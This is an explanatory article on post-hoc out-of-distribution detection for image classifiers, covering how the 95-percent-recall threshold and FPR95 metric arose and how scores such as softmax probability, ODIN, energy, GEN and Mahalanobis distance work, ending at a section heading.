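# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detection with a threshold at 95 percent in-distribution recall

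## What does a post-hoc detector do, and how is its threshold set?

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data while the model is in use. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class on a fixed list. A post-hoc detector is added to a classifier that has already been trained. It computes a score for each input from quantities inside the classifier, then accepts or rejects the input by comparing the score with a fixed threshold. A rejected input can go to a person or to a more cautious procedure. The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts 95 percent of inputs that resemble the training data.

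Classifiers need a detector because they cannot abstain. A network for ten kinds of object assigns every input to one of the ten, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and, without a detector, labels it as a dish.

The answer takes shape in the last steps of the network. The earlier layers turn the image into a vector of activations, the penultimate features. In the ResNet-18 networks that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, this vector has 512 entries. For each class, the last layer adds up the features with a different set of weights, and the sums are the logits, the raw class scores. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) into probabilities:

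$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 1 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability.

A classifier can assign a high probability to an input that belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91 percent. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) assigned a probability of 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, close to the 1.0 it assigned to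 a CIFAR-10 picture.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that these probabilities can still help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Noise images got 91 percent on average, but real digits usually got more. In a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher probability about nine times in ten. A probability is therefore a poor guide by itself, but a fairly good one when compared with the normal range for familiar data, which is measured to set the threshold.

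### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data comes from the distribution on which the classifier was trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data does not. In their survey, Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the classes are new, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different (blur, drawing style, another camera). Most image benchmarks count only new classes as OOD, because a good classifier should still recognize a blurred dog. The survey includes exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the system to refuse any input that deviates from its training data.

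To build a test, researchers usually take one whole dataset as ID and several others, with no classes in common, as OOD. The choice of OOD datasets strongly affects how hard the test is. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that runs many detectors on the same tests, sorts these datasets into two groups. Near-OOD data differs from the ID data only in its classes, while far-OOD data also has an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both made up of ordinary photographs of other things. The far group includes handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes. *OpenOOD* removed 1,305 of the scene images because they overlapped with the ID classes.

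CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class and CIFAR-10 has "truck" and "automobile", so a reasonable person might accept some near-OOD images as in-distribution (ID). Genç (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describes near-OOD more loosely, as "semantically or visually closer" to the ID classes. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor benchmark, most OOD datasets in the literature are far-OOD, so a very low error in an older paper may reflect an easier test.

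### From score to threshold

Call the detector's number the score, S(x), with higher values meaning more familiar. The largest softmax probability is one such score. Some natural quantities run the other way, such as the distance from x to the training data, and authors then put a minus sign in front. The decision rule is the same for all of them:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise reject it as OOD.}$$

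The threshold λ comes from familiar data alone, in five steps.

1. Set aside some ID data that took no part in training. This is the calibration set. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) uses a validation split with 10 percent held-out ID data.
2. Run every calibration input through the finished classifier and record its score.
3. Sort the scores and take the 5th percentile, the value that 95 percent of them reach or exceed. This is λ.
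4. Freeze λ. The same 2026 paper calls for a new threshold only if the ID task itself changes significantly.
5. For each new input, compute S(x) and compare it with λ. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier's label stands as it is.

The detector's decisions depend only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its logarithm would change λ too, but none of the decisions. The value of λ therefore has meaning only for its own classifier and score, so a threshold of 4.6 on one network is neither stricter nor laxer than one of 11 on another.

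A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the calibration set has 20 images, with these scores in order:

3.1, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3, 5.7, 6.0, 6.2, 6.5, 6.8, 7.0, 7.3, 7.5, 7.8, 8.1, 8.4, 8.8, 9.1, 9.5, 10.2, 11.0

Five percent of 20 images is one image, so λ is set to 4.6, which leaves one score below the threshold and the other 19 at or above it. Statistical software may interpolate and return a slightly lower value, such as 4.525, with the same 19 images above it. Suppose the detector then receives five OOD images with scores of 1.2, 2.4, 3.9, 5.5 and 7.1. It rejects the first three and accepts the last two.

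Four rates describe this outcome. Familiar data is the positive class here, which can be confusing because people usually call the alarm "positive".

- ID recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts: 19 of 20, or 95 percent.
- The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects: 1 of 20, or 5 percent, by design.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts: 2 of 5, or 40 percent.
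- FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives 95 percent ID recall, so it is 40 percent too. Lower is better. (Some papers swap the positive and negative classes, which changes what the name measures.)

None of these rates depends on how common OOD inputs are. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes a deployed detector's inputs as a mixture in which the share of OOD data, π, is not known in advance. A detector that accepts 40 percent of OOD inputs as in-distribution does so whether they make up a thousandth of the stream or half of it, though the number of mistakes is very different.

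Other thresholds would trade one error for the other:

| λ | ID recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 100% | 60% |
| 4.6 | 95% | 40% |
| 5.7 | 80% | 20% |
| 7.3 | 50% | 0% |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible λ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. *In or Out?* (2023) specifies that ties count as half. The example has 20 × 5 = 100 such pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 85 of them, so the AUROC is 85 percent. Random scores would give 50 percent on average.

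FPR95 describes one point on the ROC curve, while AUROC summarizes the whole curve, so the two can disagree about which score is better. Liu and colleagues compared the largest softmax probability with their energy score, which they compute from the logits, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the OOD data. The energy score cut FPR95 from 48.5 to 35.6 percent, but its AUROC was slightly worse, at 91.0 against 91.9. Energy is the better choice here for a detector that will run at 95 percent recall, but the results are less conclusive for someone who has not yet chosen an operating point.

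### Where the 95 percent comes from

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate detectors. They deliberately avoided evaluating at a single threshold, such as 95 percent in-distribution recall, because they reasoned that the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. They instead reported AUROC, which "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection", and the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how common each class is.

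A year later, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced the fixed point in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their detector, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters the input image before taking the largest softmax probability. The first result they report for it is the false positive rate at 95 percent recall. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet images as the OOD data, ODIN reduced that rate from 34.7 to 4.3 percent. The AUROC on the same data rose from 95.3 to 99.1, a much less striking change, which may partly explain why the newer metric caught on. The false positive rate can also remain high with ODIN. When Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 as OOD data, a DenseNet with ODIN still accepted 81.1 percent of the OOD images.

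Liang and colleagues define the metric but don't justify the choice of 95 percent. Others adopted the figure immediately. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reported the percentage of OOD images rejected at 95 percent recall, which is 100 minus FPR95.

The 95 percent figure is older than the field. In 2007 Winder and Brown, in *Learning Local Image Descriptors*, compared methods for deciding whether two small image patches show the same physical spot. They tuned their methods by the area under the ROC curve but reported the percentage of false matches at the point where 95 percent of the correct matches are found. They gave no reason for choosing 95 either. *HPatches* (2017), a later benchmark for the same task, gives a reason for reporting a single point. Wrong pairs vastly outnumber right ones in patch matching,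 and FPR95 suits such imbalanced data better than the area under the curve, though it ignores the rest of the curve. *HPatches* itself recommends precision and recall.

It is unclear whether the ODIN paper took the metric from patch matching, since it cites nothing on the subject. A year later, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) cited patch-matching papers for the metric. It also offered the closest thing to a justification in the early literature, arguing that a single strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, and that catching nearly all of one class while misclassifying few examples of the other is useful in practice. These reasons support a strict threshold but not 95 percent specifically, and the paper used 90 percent for its text classifiers.

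In 2018, researchers had not settled on ID recall as the basis for setting the threshold. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) recommends calibrating it on a small set of OOD examples if any are available, and otherwise on ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

One could also read the 95 percent threshold as the 5 percent significance level of classical statistics. Xue, He and colleagues (2022) make this exact in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*, where rejecting an input below the threshold is the same as rejecting, at the 0.05 level, the hypothesis that it is ID. This reading is sound, but it came five years after ODIN and does not explain why 95 percent was chosen. Authors now mostly don't try to explain the choice. *DAVIS* (2026), for example, sets its detector's threshold at 95 percent "by convention".

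### Why the method is attractive

Much of the appeal of post-hoc detection is that it leaves the classifier unchanged. Yang and colleagues point out that the cost of retraining can be prohibitive for a system already in production. Leaving the network unchanged also preserves its accuracy, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) says that post-hoc methods generally involve no trade-off with ID classification. The classifier's labels stay the same, but users now get no label for about one in twenty familiar inputs, including some that the classifier would have got right.

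Setting the threshold also requires no OOD examples. Liang and colleagues observed that the possible OOD inputs are endless, which makes adding them to the training set impractical. Sun and colleagues say their own threshold "does not depend on OOD data". A hospital or a car maker can therefore set λ before seeing any OOD inputs.

Post-hoc detection takes little computation. Scoring the calibration set requires only forward passes through the network, all before deployment, and Xue and colleagues note that a standard post-hoc detector keeps only the threshold from that stage. The computation needed for each new input depends on the score. A score based on logits adds a line or two of arithmetic to a prediction the system already makes. ODIN has to compute a gradient to alter the image. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues needs the stored features of the training images, although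 modern search software can do the lookup in milliseconds.

Post-hoc detectors are convenient, but they depend on a classifier that nobody trained for detection. Lee and colleagues raised this problem early, and their results support it. They tested a VGG network that classified CIFAR-10 with about 80 percent accuracy, using its largest softmax probability as the score. At 95 percent recall, it accepted 86 percent of the scene photographs in the LSUN dataset as in-distribution. In the ODIN experiments, the same score on a DenseNet with 95 percent accuracy accepted between 34 and 39 percent, depending on how the photographs were cut to size. The two teams may have prepared their images differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

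## How do scores read the classifier's outputs?

The simplest post-hoc scores use only the logits and the softmax probabilities. Most are several years old but still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposed a new score and compared it with baselines including maximum softmax probability, ODIN, maximum logit, KL matching and energy. All these scores start from the same outputs, but they can rank two inputs differently by familiarity.

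### Maximum softmax probability

The oldest of these scores is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The top probability should separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs because of how classifiers are trained. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Minimizing it drives that probability towards one on the training images and also raises it on new images that resemble them. Training does not directly raise the top probability on unfamiliar images, though it can be high anyway.

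A low score may mean that an image is unfamiliar or just that it is hard to classify. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to detect familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, and on CIFAR-10 it did this about as well (an AUROC of 93) as it detected unfamiliar scenes (95). The problem grows with the number of classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) points out that several of ImageNet's thousand classes look very much alike. A classifier may assign nearly all the probability to dogs but split it between two breeds, which lowers the score.

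A high value can mislead as well. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) gives an example in which each input is a single number. The familiar data forms two bell curves, one per class, centred on −2 and 2. At zero the classes are equally likely, so the score takes its lowest possible value, 0.5, even though familiar data is about a quarter as dense there as at the peaks. Beyond 4 there is hardly any familiar data, but the score is practically 1.

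A three-class classifier might give one input logits of 10, 8 and 0, and another logits of 4, 0 and 0. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.96, so the second input counts as more familiar. The first scores lower only because its second logit is also high; with logits of 10, 0 and 0, it would have scored 0.9999.

### ODIN

Liang and colleagues compute the ODIN score in five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class, ŷ.
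2. Divide every logit by a temperature T, such as 1,000, before applying softmax.
3. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of ŷ's probability with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives the direction in which each pixel must change to raise that probability.
4. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x; T)\right)$$

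5. Run the altered image through the network and take its largest softmax probability, again at temperature T, as the score.

If the detector accepts the image, the label still comes from the unaltered version.

A high temperature squeezes all the probabilities towards 1/K, where K is the number of classes. They become useless as probabilities, but the ranking of inputs can change for the better. Liang and colleagues show that at a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others:

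$$U_1(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \neq \hat y} \left( f_{\hat y}(x) - f_k(x) \right)$$

The two example inputs have average gaps of 6 and 4. At a temperature of 1,000, with the image unchanged, their scores are 0.3347 and 0.3342, so the first input now ranks as more familiar. The order flips at a temperature of about 3.3.

A high softmax temperature helps because familiar images often have a close runner-up class. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog whose "dog" logit is not far above its "cat" logit, while the logits for "car" and "truck" are well below. An unfamiliar image in the same comparison had one large logit, and the rest were about equal. Ordinary softmax gives the dog a lower score because its "cat" logit is also high, and a high temperature largely removes this effect. The benefit levels off above a temperature of about 100.

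ODIN changes the image's pixels to raise the probability of the class the network has predicted, whereas an adversarial attack typically changes them to lower the probability of the correct class. To a first approximation, ODIN's change raises the logarithm of the score by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Liang and colleagues found that these gradients tend to be larger for familiar images, so the scores of those images rise more. A large ε makes detection worse, probably because the approximation becomes inaccurate. ODIN therefore needs good values for both T and ε, and they tuned these on OOD images.

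### What softmax discards

Adding the same constant c to every logit has no effect on the probabilities:

$$\frac{e^{f_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{f_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_k$$

Softmax keeps the gaps between the logits and discards their overall level, so logits of (10, 8, 0), (3, 1, −7) and (110, 108, 100) all produce the same probabilities. ODIN cannot recover the level because both of its steps use softmax.

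If familiar images tend to have larger logits, the level is worth keeping. The simplest way to keep it is to skip softmax and use the maximum logit:

$$S_{\text{max logit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes. Such a classifier may split the probability between two similar breeds of dog, but the larger of their two logits can stay high. The results fit this explanation. Average AUROC was almost the same on CIFAR-10 (90.2, against 90.1 for maximum softmax probability), but rose from 76.0 to 85.8 on Places365, a large collection of scenes. The maximum logit also suits classifiers that label each pixel of a street scene. Softmax confidence dips along the border between two objects, so a detector based on it raises alarms there. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues suggest that the maximum logit can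 stay level across the border, and they saw fewer such alarms with it.

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Liu and colleagues took the name "energy" from physics, where states with lower energy are more likely. They define energy as the negative of this formula, then flip the sign so that familiar inputs score higher. The example inputs score 10.13 and 4.04, so the energy score ranks the first as more familiar, while maximum softmax probability ranks the second as more familiar. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 7 from each of the first input's logits lowers its score to 3.13, below the second's, without changing its probabilities.

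A short identity connects the three scores:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{max logit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Liu and colleagues argue against softmax because the log of the top softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In their example, a house-number image had a top probability of 0.99, almost the same as a CIFAR-10 image, but its energy score was 7.11 compared with 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image.

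The identity also shows a weakness of energy. For a given maximum logit, the energy score is higher when the classifier is less sure of its answer, by up to log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. With a thousand classes, an input whose logits are all 5 has an energy score of 11.9, about the same as one with a single logit of 11.9 and 999 zeros, although the classifier is completely undecided on the first and has a clear answer for the second. Energy is not reliably better than softmax in practice either. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) found in *GEN* that it had a higher FPR95 than softmax on four of six ImageNet classifiers.

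### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer energy. A natural detector would use the density of the familiar data, which is high where such data is common, and reject inputs where the density is low. In an energy-based model, the density follows directly from the energy:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z} = \frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}{Z}$$

Z makes the density integrate to one over all possible inputs. It is the same for every x, so the energy score and the logarithm of this density rank inputs identically. The paper adds that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images and concludes that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

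The formula alone does not show that this density matches that of the training data, because almost any function of x can be turned into a density by dividing it by the right constant, provided the constant is finite. Whether the two densities match depends on training.

The claim about training is partly right. Suppose that y is the correct class of a training image, and that gradient descent takes a small step directly on the image's logits. The energy score changes in proportion to

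$$p_y - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is never negative when y has the largest probability, so training tends to raise the energy score of images that the network classifies correctly. But detection also requires the score to be lower where familiar data is rare, and cross-entropy does not ensure this. Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so a network could add a constant to all of an input's logits, with a different constant for each input, and change the energy without changing the loss.

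*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) pointed out this freedom a year before the energy paper. It also introduced the idea of reading a density from a classifier's logits. It added a second training objective for the density itself instead of relying on cross-entropy to get it right, which required generating artificial images throughout training. Even with this objective, the density separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers less well than the same network's maximum softmax probability, with an AUROC of 67 against 89. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses the freedom in a proof about energy-based training, where the right offset on the logits can produce any desired energy without changing the class probabilities.

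The two bell curves show how badly this can go. Morteza and Li write down two sets of logits for them:

$$f_\pm(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x \mp 2)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f'_\pm(x) = \pm 2x - 2$$

The upper sign is for the class centred on 2, the lower for the class centred on −2. Expanding the square shows that the two sets differ only by −x²/2, which is the same for both classes, so they give identical probabilities and the same cross-entropy. With the first set, the energy score falls from about 0 at x = 2 to −32 at x = 10, by the same amount as the logarithm of the density. With the second set, it rises from 2 to 18, so a detector using that set would rate an input as more familiar as it moved away from all the familiar data. The second set is also the more natural one for a classifier, because a single linear layer computes it.

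Yixuan Li co-wrote both the energy paper and this counterexample. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, say that energy does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood. They fix the length of the feature vectors and train the network so that each class forms a cluster of a specified shape. Under that model, the log-sum-exp formula gives the log-density of the features, up to constants. This requires retraining, which a post-hoc detector is supposed to avoid. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the original claim that energy is "provably aligned" with the density, although Morteza and Li had published their counterexample the year before.

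Energy can still be a good score, because trained networks often give familiar images larger logits. But the density argument doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked on each new network. A closer match to density also doesn't guarantee fewer errors at 95 percent recall. Morteza and Li built a version of energy to match the density of the network's features. Its AUROC was better than ordinary energy's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was worse, at 37.2 percent against 33.0 percent.

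### Using the whole set of probabilities

Other scores still use only the probabilities, which don't preserve the overall level of the logits, but try to extract more information from them. KL matching accounts for differences in the classifier's typical confidence from class to class. If the classifier usually splits its probability between two breeds of dog, a similar split on a picture of one of them should not count as evidence that the picture is out-of-distribution.

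Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, who proposed KL matching along with the maximum logit, first build a template for each class. They take the held-out familiar images that the classifier assigns to class k and average their probability vectors to get the template d_k. This requires no labels, since the classifier's own predictions sort the images. The score of a new input is the negative of its distance from the nearest template, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

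$$S_{\text{KL}}(x) = -\min_k \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j(x) \log \frac{p_j(x)}{d_{k,j}}$$

Suppose familiar images of the first class in the three-class example usually get probabilities of about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, because the second class looks similar. The input with logits of 10, 8 and 0 then has a KL divergence of only 0.012 from this template, while the one with logits of 4, 0 and 0 has a divergence of 0.096. KL matching would rank the first input as more familiar, even though its top probability is lower, because its probabilities are closer to the template.

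The method needs in-distribution data for the templates as well as for the threshold. It also compares K probabilities with each of K templates, where K is the number of classes, so computation grows with K². *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes this as no problem at a thousand classes but prohibitive at tens of thousands. The method's inventors found that it performed about as well as the maximum logit and dropped it from their later experiments because it was less convenient.

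GEN, short for generalized entropy, needs no templates. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried a close relative of the standard version, Shannon entropy. Its results were highly correlated with those of maximum softmax probability. Liu, Lochman and Zach replace it with a formula that reacts more strongly to small amounts of doubt:

$$S_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma} \left(1 - p_{(m)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

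Here p₍₁₎ is the largest probability, p₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. The paper recommends γ = 0.1 and, for a thousand classes, M = 100.

Generalized entropy is based on the idea that training pushes the probability of one class towards one and the rest towards zero. Familiar inputs should therefore give probabilities very close to these values, so even a small departure can indicate an unfamiliar input. Setting γ = 0.1 magnifies such departures. For example, when a two-class classifier gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Shannon entropy is at 8 percent of its maximum, while generalized entropy is at 72 percent.

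This sensitivity is why the sum stops at M. Suppose 900 of a thousand classes each have a probability of one in a million. Together they would add 226 to the entropy, while no single class can add more than 0.87. If those probabilities fell to one in ten million, the total would drop by 46, even though probabilities this small are mostly noise.

GEN works even when a commercial system reveals only its probabilities. But like the softmax scores, it fails when the network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input, because the probabilities then show no uncertainty for GEN to magnify. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* makes the same objection to maximum softmax probability, energy and GEN, which all rely on the output layer and perform worse when it is overconfident.

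### Only the order matters

The scores come in very different units, as the two example inputs show:

| Score | Logits (10, 8, 0) | Logits (4, 0, 0) | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.96 | second |
| ODIN at T = 1,000, image unaltered | 0.3347 | 0.3342 | first |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 4 | first |
| Energy | 10.13 | 4.04 | first |
| KL matching, with the invented template | −0.012 | −0.096 | first |
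| Negative Shannon entropy | −0.37 | −0.18 | second |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, all three classes | −1.96 | −2.05 | first |
| GEN, γ = 0.1, top two classes | −1.60 | −1.38 | second |

Detection depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size or the gaps between them. If we apply any strictly increasing function g, such as the logarithm, to the scores, the threshold becomes g(λ), and S(x) ≥ λ exactly when g(S(x)) ≥ g(λ). (If software sets the threshold by interpolating between two calibration scores, an input that falls between them could move to the other side of the threshold.) This equivalence holds at every threshold, so FPR95 and AUROC also stay the same. Stretching apart ODIN's nearly identical scores of 0.3347 and 0.3342 would therefore not improve detection.

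A new score can therefore only help by changing the order of inputs. With two classes, maximum softmax probability, its high-temperature version, Shannon entropy and GEN (with both classes included) all rank inputs by the size of the gap between the two logits, so they give identical decisions at 95 percent recall. They can differ only when there are three or more classes.

The rule applies to the finished score, not to the logits that go into it. Dividing every logit by the same temperature is a monotone transformation that preserves the ranking by maximum logit, but it reverses the softmax ranking of the two example inputs and can alter the energy ranking. This conflicts with Liu, Lochman and Zach's suggestion that monotone transformations of the logits should leave the AUROC of maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy unaffected. At very high temperatures, energy ranks inputs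 by their average logit, which may be why Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made detection worse. They recommend leaving it at 1.

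## How do scores read the classifier's internal features?

The logits leave out part of what the network computes about an image. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate features h(x) plus a constant:

$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top h(x) + b_k$$

A ResNet-50, a standard image network, computes 2,048 features from an image and combines them in weighted sums to produce 1,000 logits, one for each ImageNet class. Because there are fewer logits than features, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment that used such changes to produce images that looked like nothing in the training data but that the classifier still labelled with high confidence. Scores based only on logits or probabilities cannot detect these changes, so several methods use the features directly.

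### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a cloud of points with a normal distribution. From the N labelled training images they compute the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k} \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} \left(h(x_i) - \mu_k\right)\left(h(x_i) - \mu_k\right)^\top$$

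The covariance matrix records how widely the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k \left(h(x) - \mu_k\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x) - \mu_k\right)$$

Because of the inverse matrix, a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar features vary a lot.

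Suppose a network has two features and two classes. Four training images of the first class have the features (−4, −1), (−4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 1), so their mean is (0, 0). The second class has the same pattern shifted up by 10, with its mean at (0, 10). Within each class the first feature has a variance of 16, the second has a variance of 1, and they do not vary together:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/16 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

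Two new inputs arrive, and the first class is the nearer one for both:

| Features | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 | 6²/16 + 0²/1 = 2.25 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0²/16 + 3²/1 = 9 |

The second input is more familiar by Euclidean distance, but the first is more familiar by Mahalanobis distance. This is because the first input's deviation of 6 is only 1.5 standard deviations in the first feature, while the second input's deviation of 3 is three standard deviations in the second feature. If the features were normally distributed with these variances, the 95 percent threshold would be about −6, so the detector would accept the first input and reject the second.

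Lee and colleagues justify the normal distributions by a link to softmax. If every class is normal with the same covariance, the logarithm of its density is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k) = \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

The first two terms on the right are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. In the example of the two bell curves, this last term is the −x²/2 that the second set of logits lacked, so their energy rose far from all the familiar data. Mahalanobis distance keeps the term, so its score falls there.

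If the features in each class are normally distributed with a shared covariance, the resulting classifier is a softmax, but a softmax classifier can also work well with features that are not normal. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow such a distribution. Their evidence is that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as softmax. This suggests that the means are useful for classification, but it is weak evidence about how features are distributed far from the means, where the threshold lies. Sun and colleagues, who proposed the nearest-neighbour score, ran a standard statistical test on their own network's features and rejected normality for every class.

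The original method also changed the pixels slightly to raise the score, as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers of the network. Together, these steps reduced FPR95 from 45.5 to 3.6 percent on one test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Most later work uses only the penultimate features. Wang and colleagues found that adding earlier layers made the score much worse on a large ImageNet network.

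### Subtracting a background distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance often misses near-OOD images. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) investigates why by splitting the distance into a sum over independent directions, the eigenvectors of Σ. The network was trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. In the 120 directions where CIFAR-100 features vary most, the CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means than the CIFAR-100 images were. In the remaining directions, both sets were about equally far away, but those directions contributed so much to the total distance that they hid the difference.

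Their remedy is to fit one more normal distribution to all the training features, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to this background:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_k \left[ (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k) - (h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0) \right]$$

The relative Mahalanobis score is an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. A direction in which the classes do not differ adds nearly the same amount to both distances, so it cancels out. Ren and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which only one direction separated familiar from unfamiliar points. The plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 83 percent, and the relative score separated the points perfectly.

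In the two-feature example, the background mean is (0, 5) and the background variances are 16 and 26. The input at (6, 0) has a background distance of 2.25 + 0.96, so its relative distance is −0.96. The first feature has no effect on the relative distance. An input at (60, 0), about fourteen standard deviations from the nearest training image, would also have a relative distance of −0.96, so the detector would treat the two inputs as equally familiar.

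This blind spot is general because Σ₀ equals Σ plus the spread of the class means, so the relative score depends on the features through at most K − 1 combinations of them, nine for a ten-class network. These combinations tell the classes apart, which helps with near-OOD images that differ from the training data in the same ways that the classes differ from one another. Anything unusual in the other directions has no effect on the score. The correction also matters less when the features already concentrate on the classes. Ren and colleagues found little or no advantage for it on some large networks after further training on the familiar classes. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead addresses the problem by adjusting the covariance matrix, and reports better near-OOD results for both the plain and the relative distance.

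### Normalizing the length of the features

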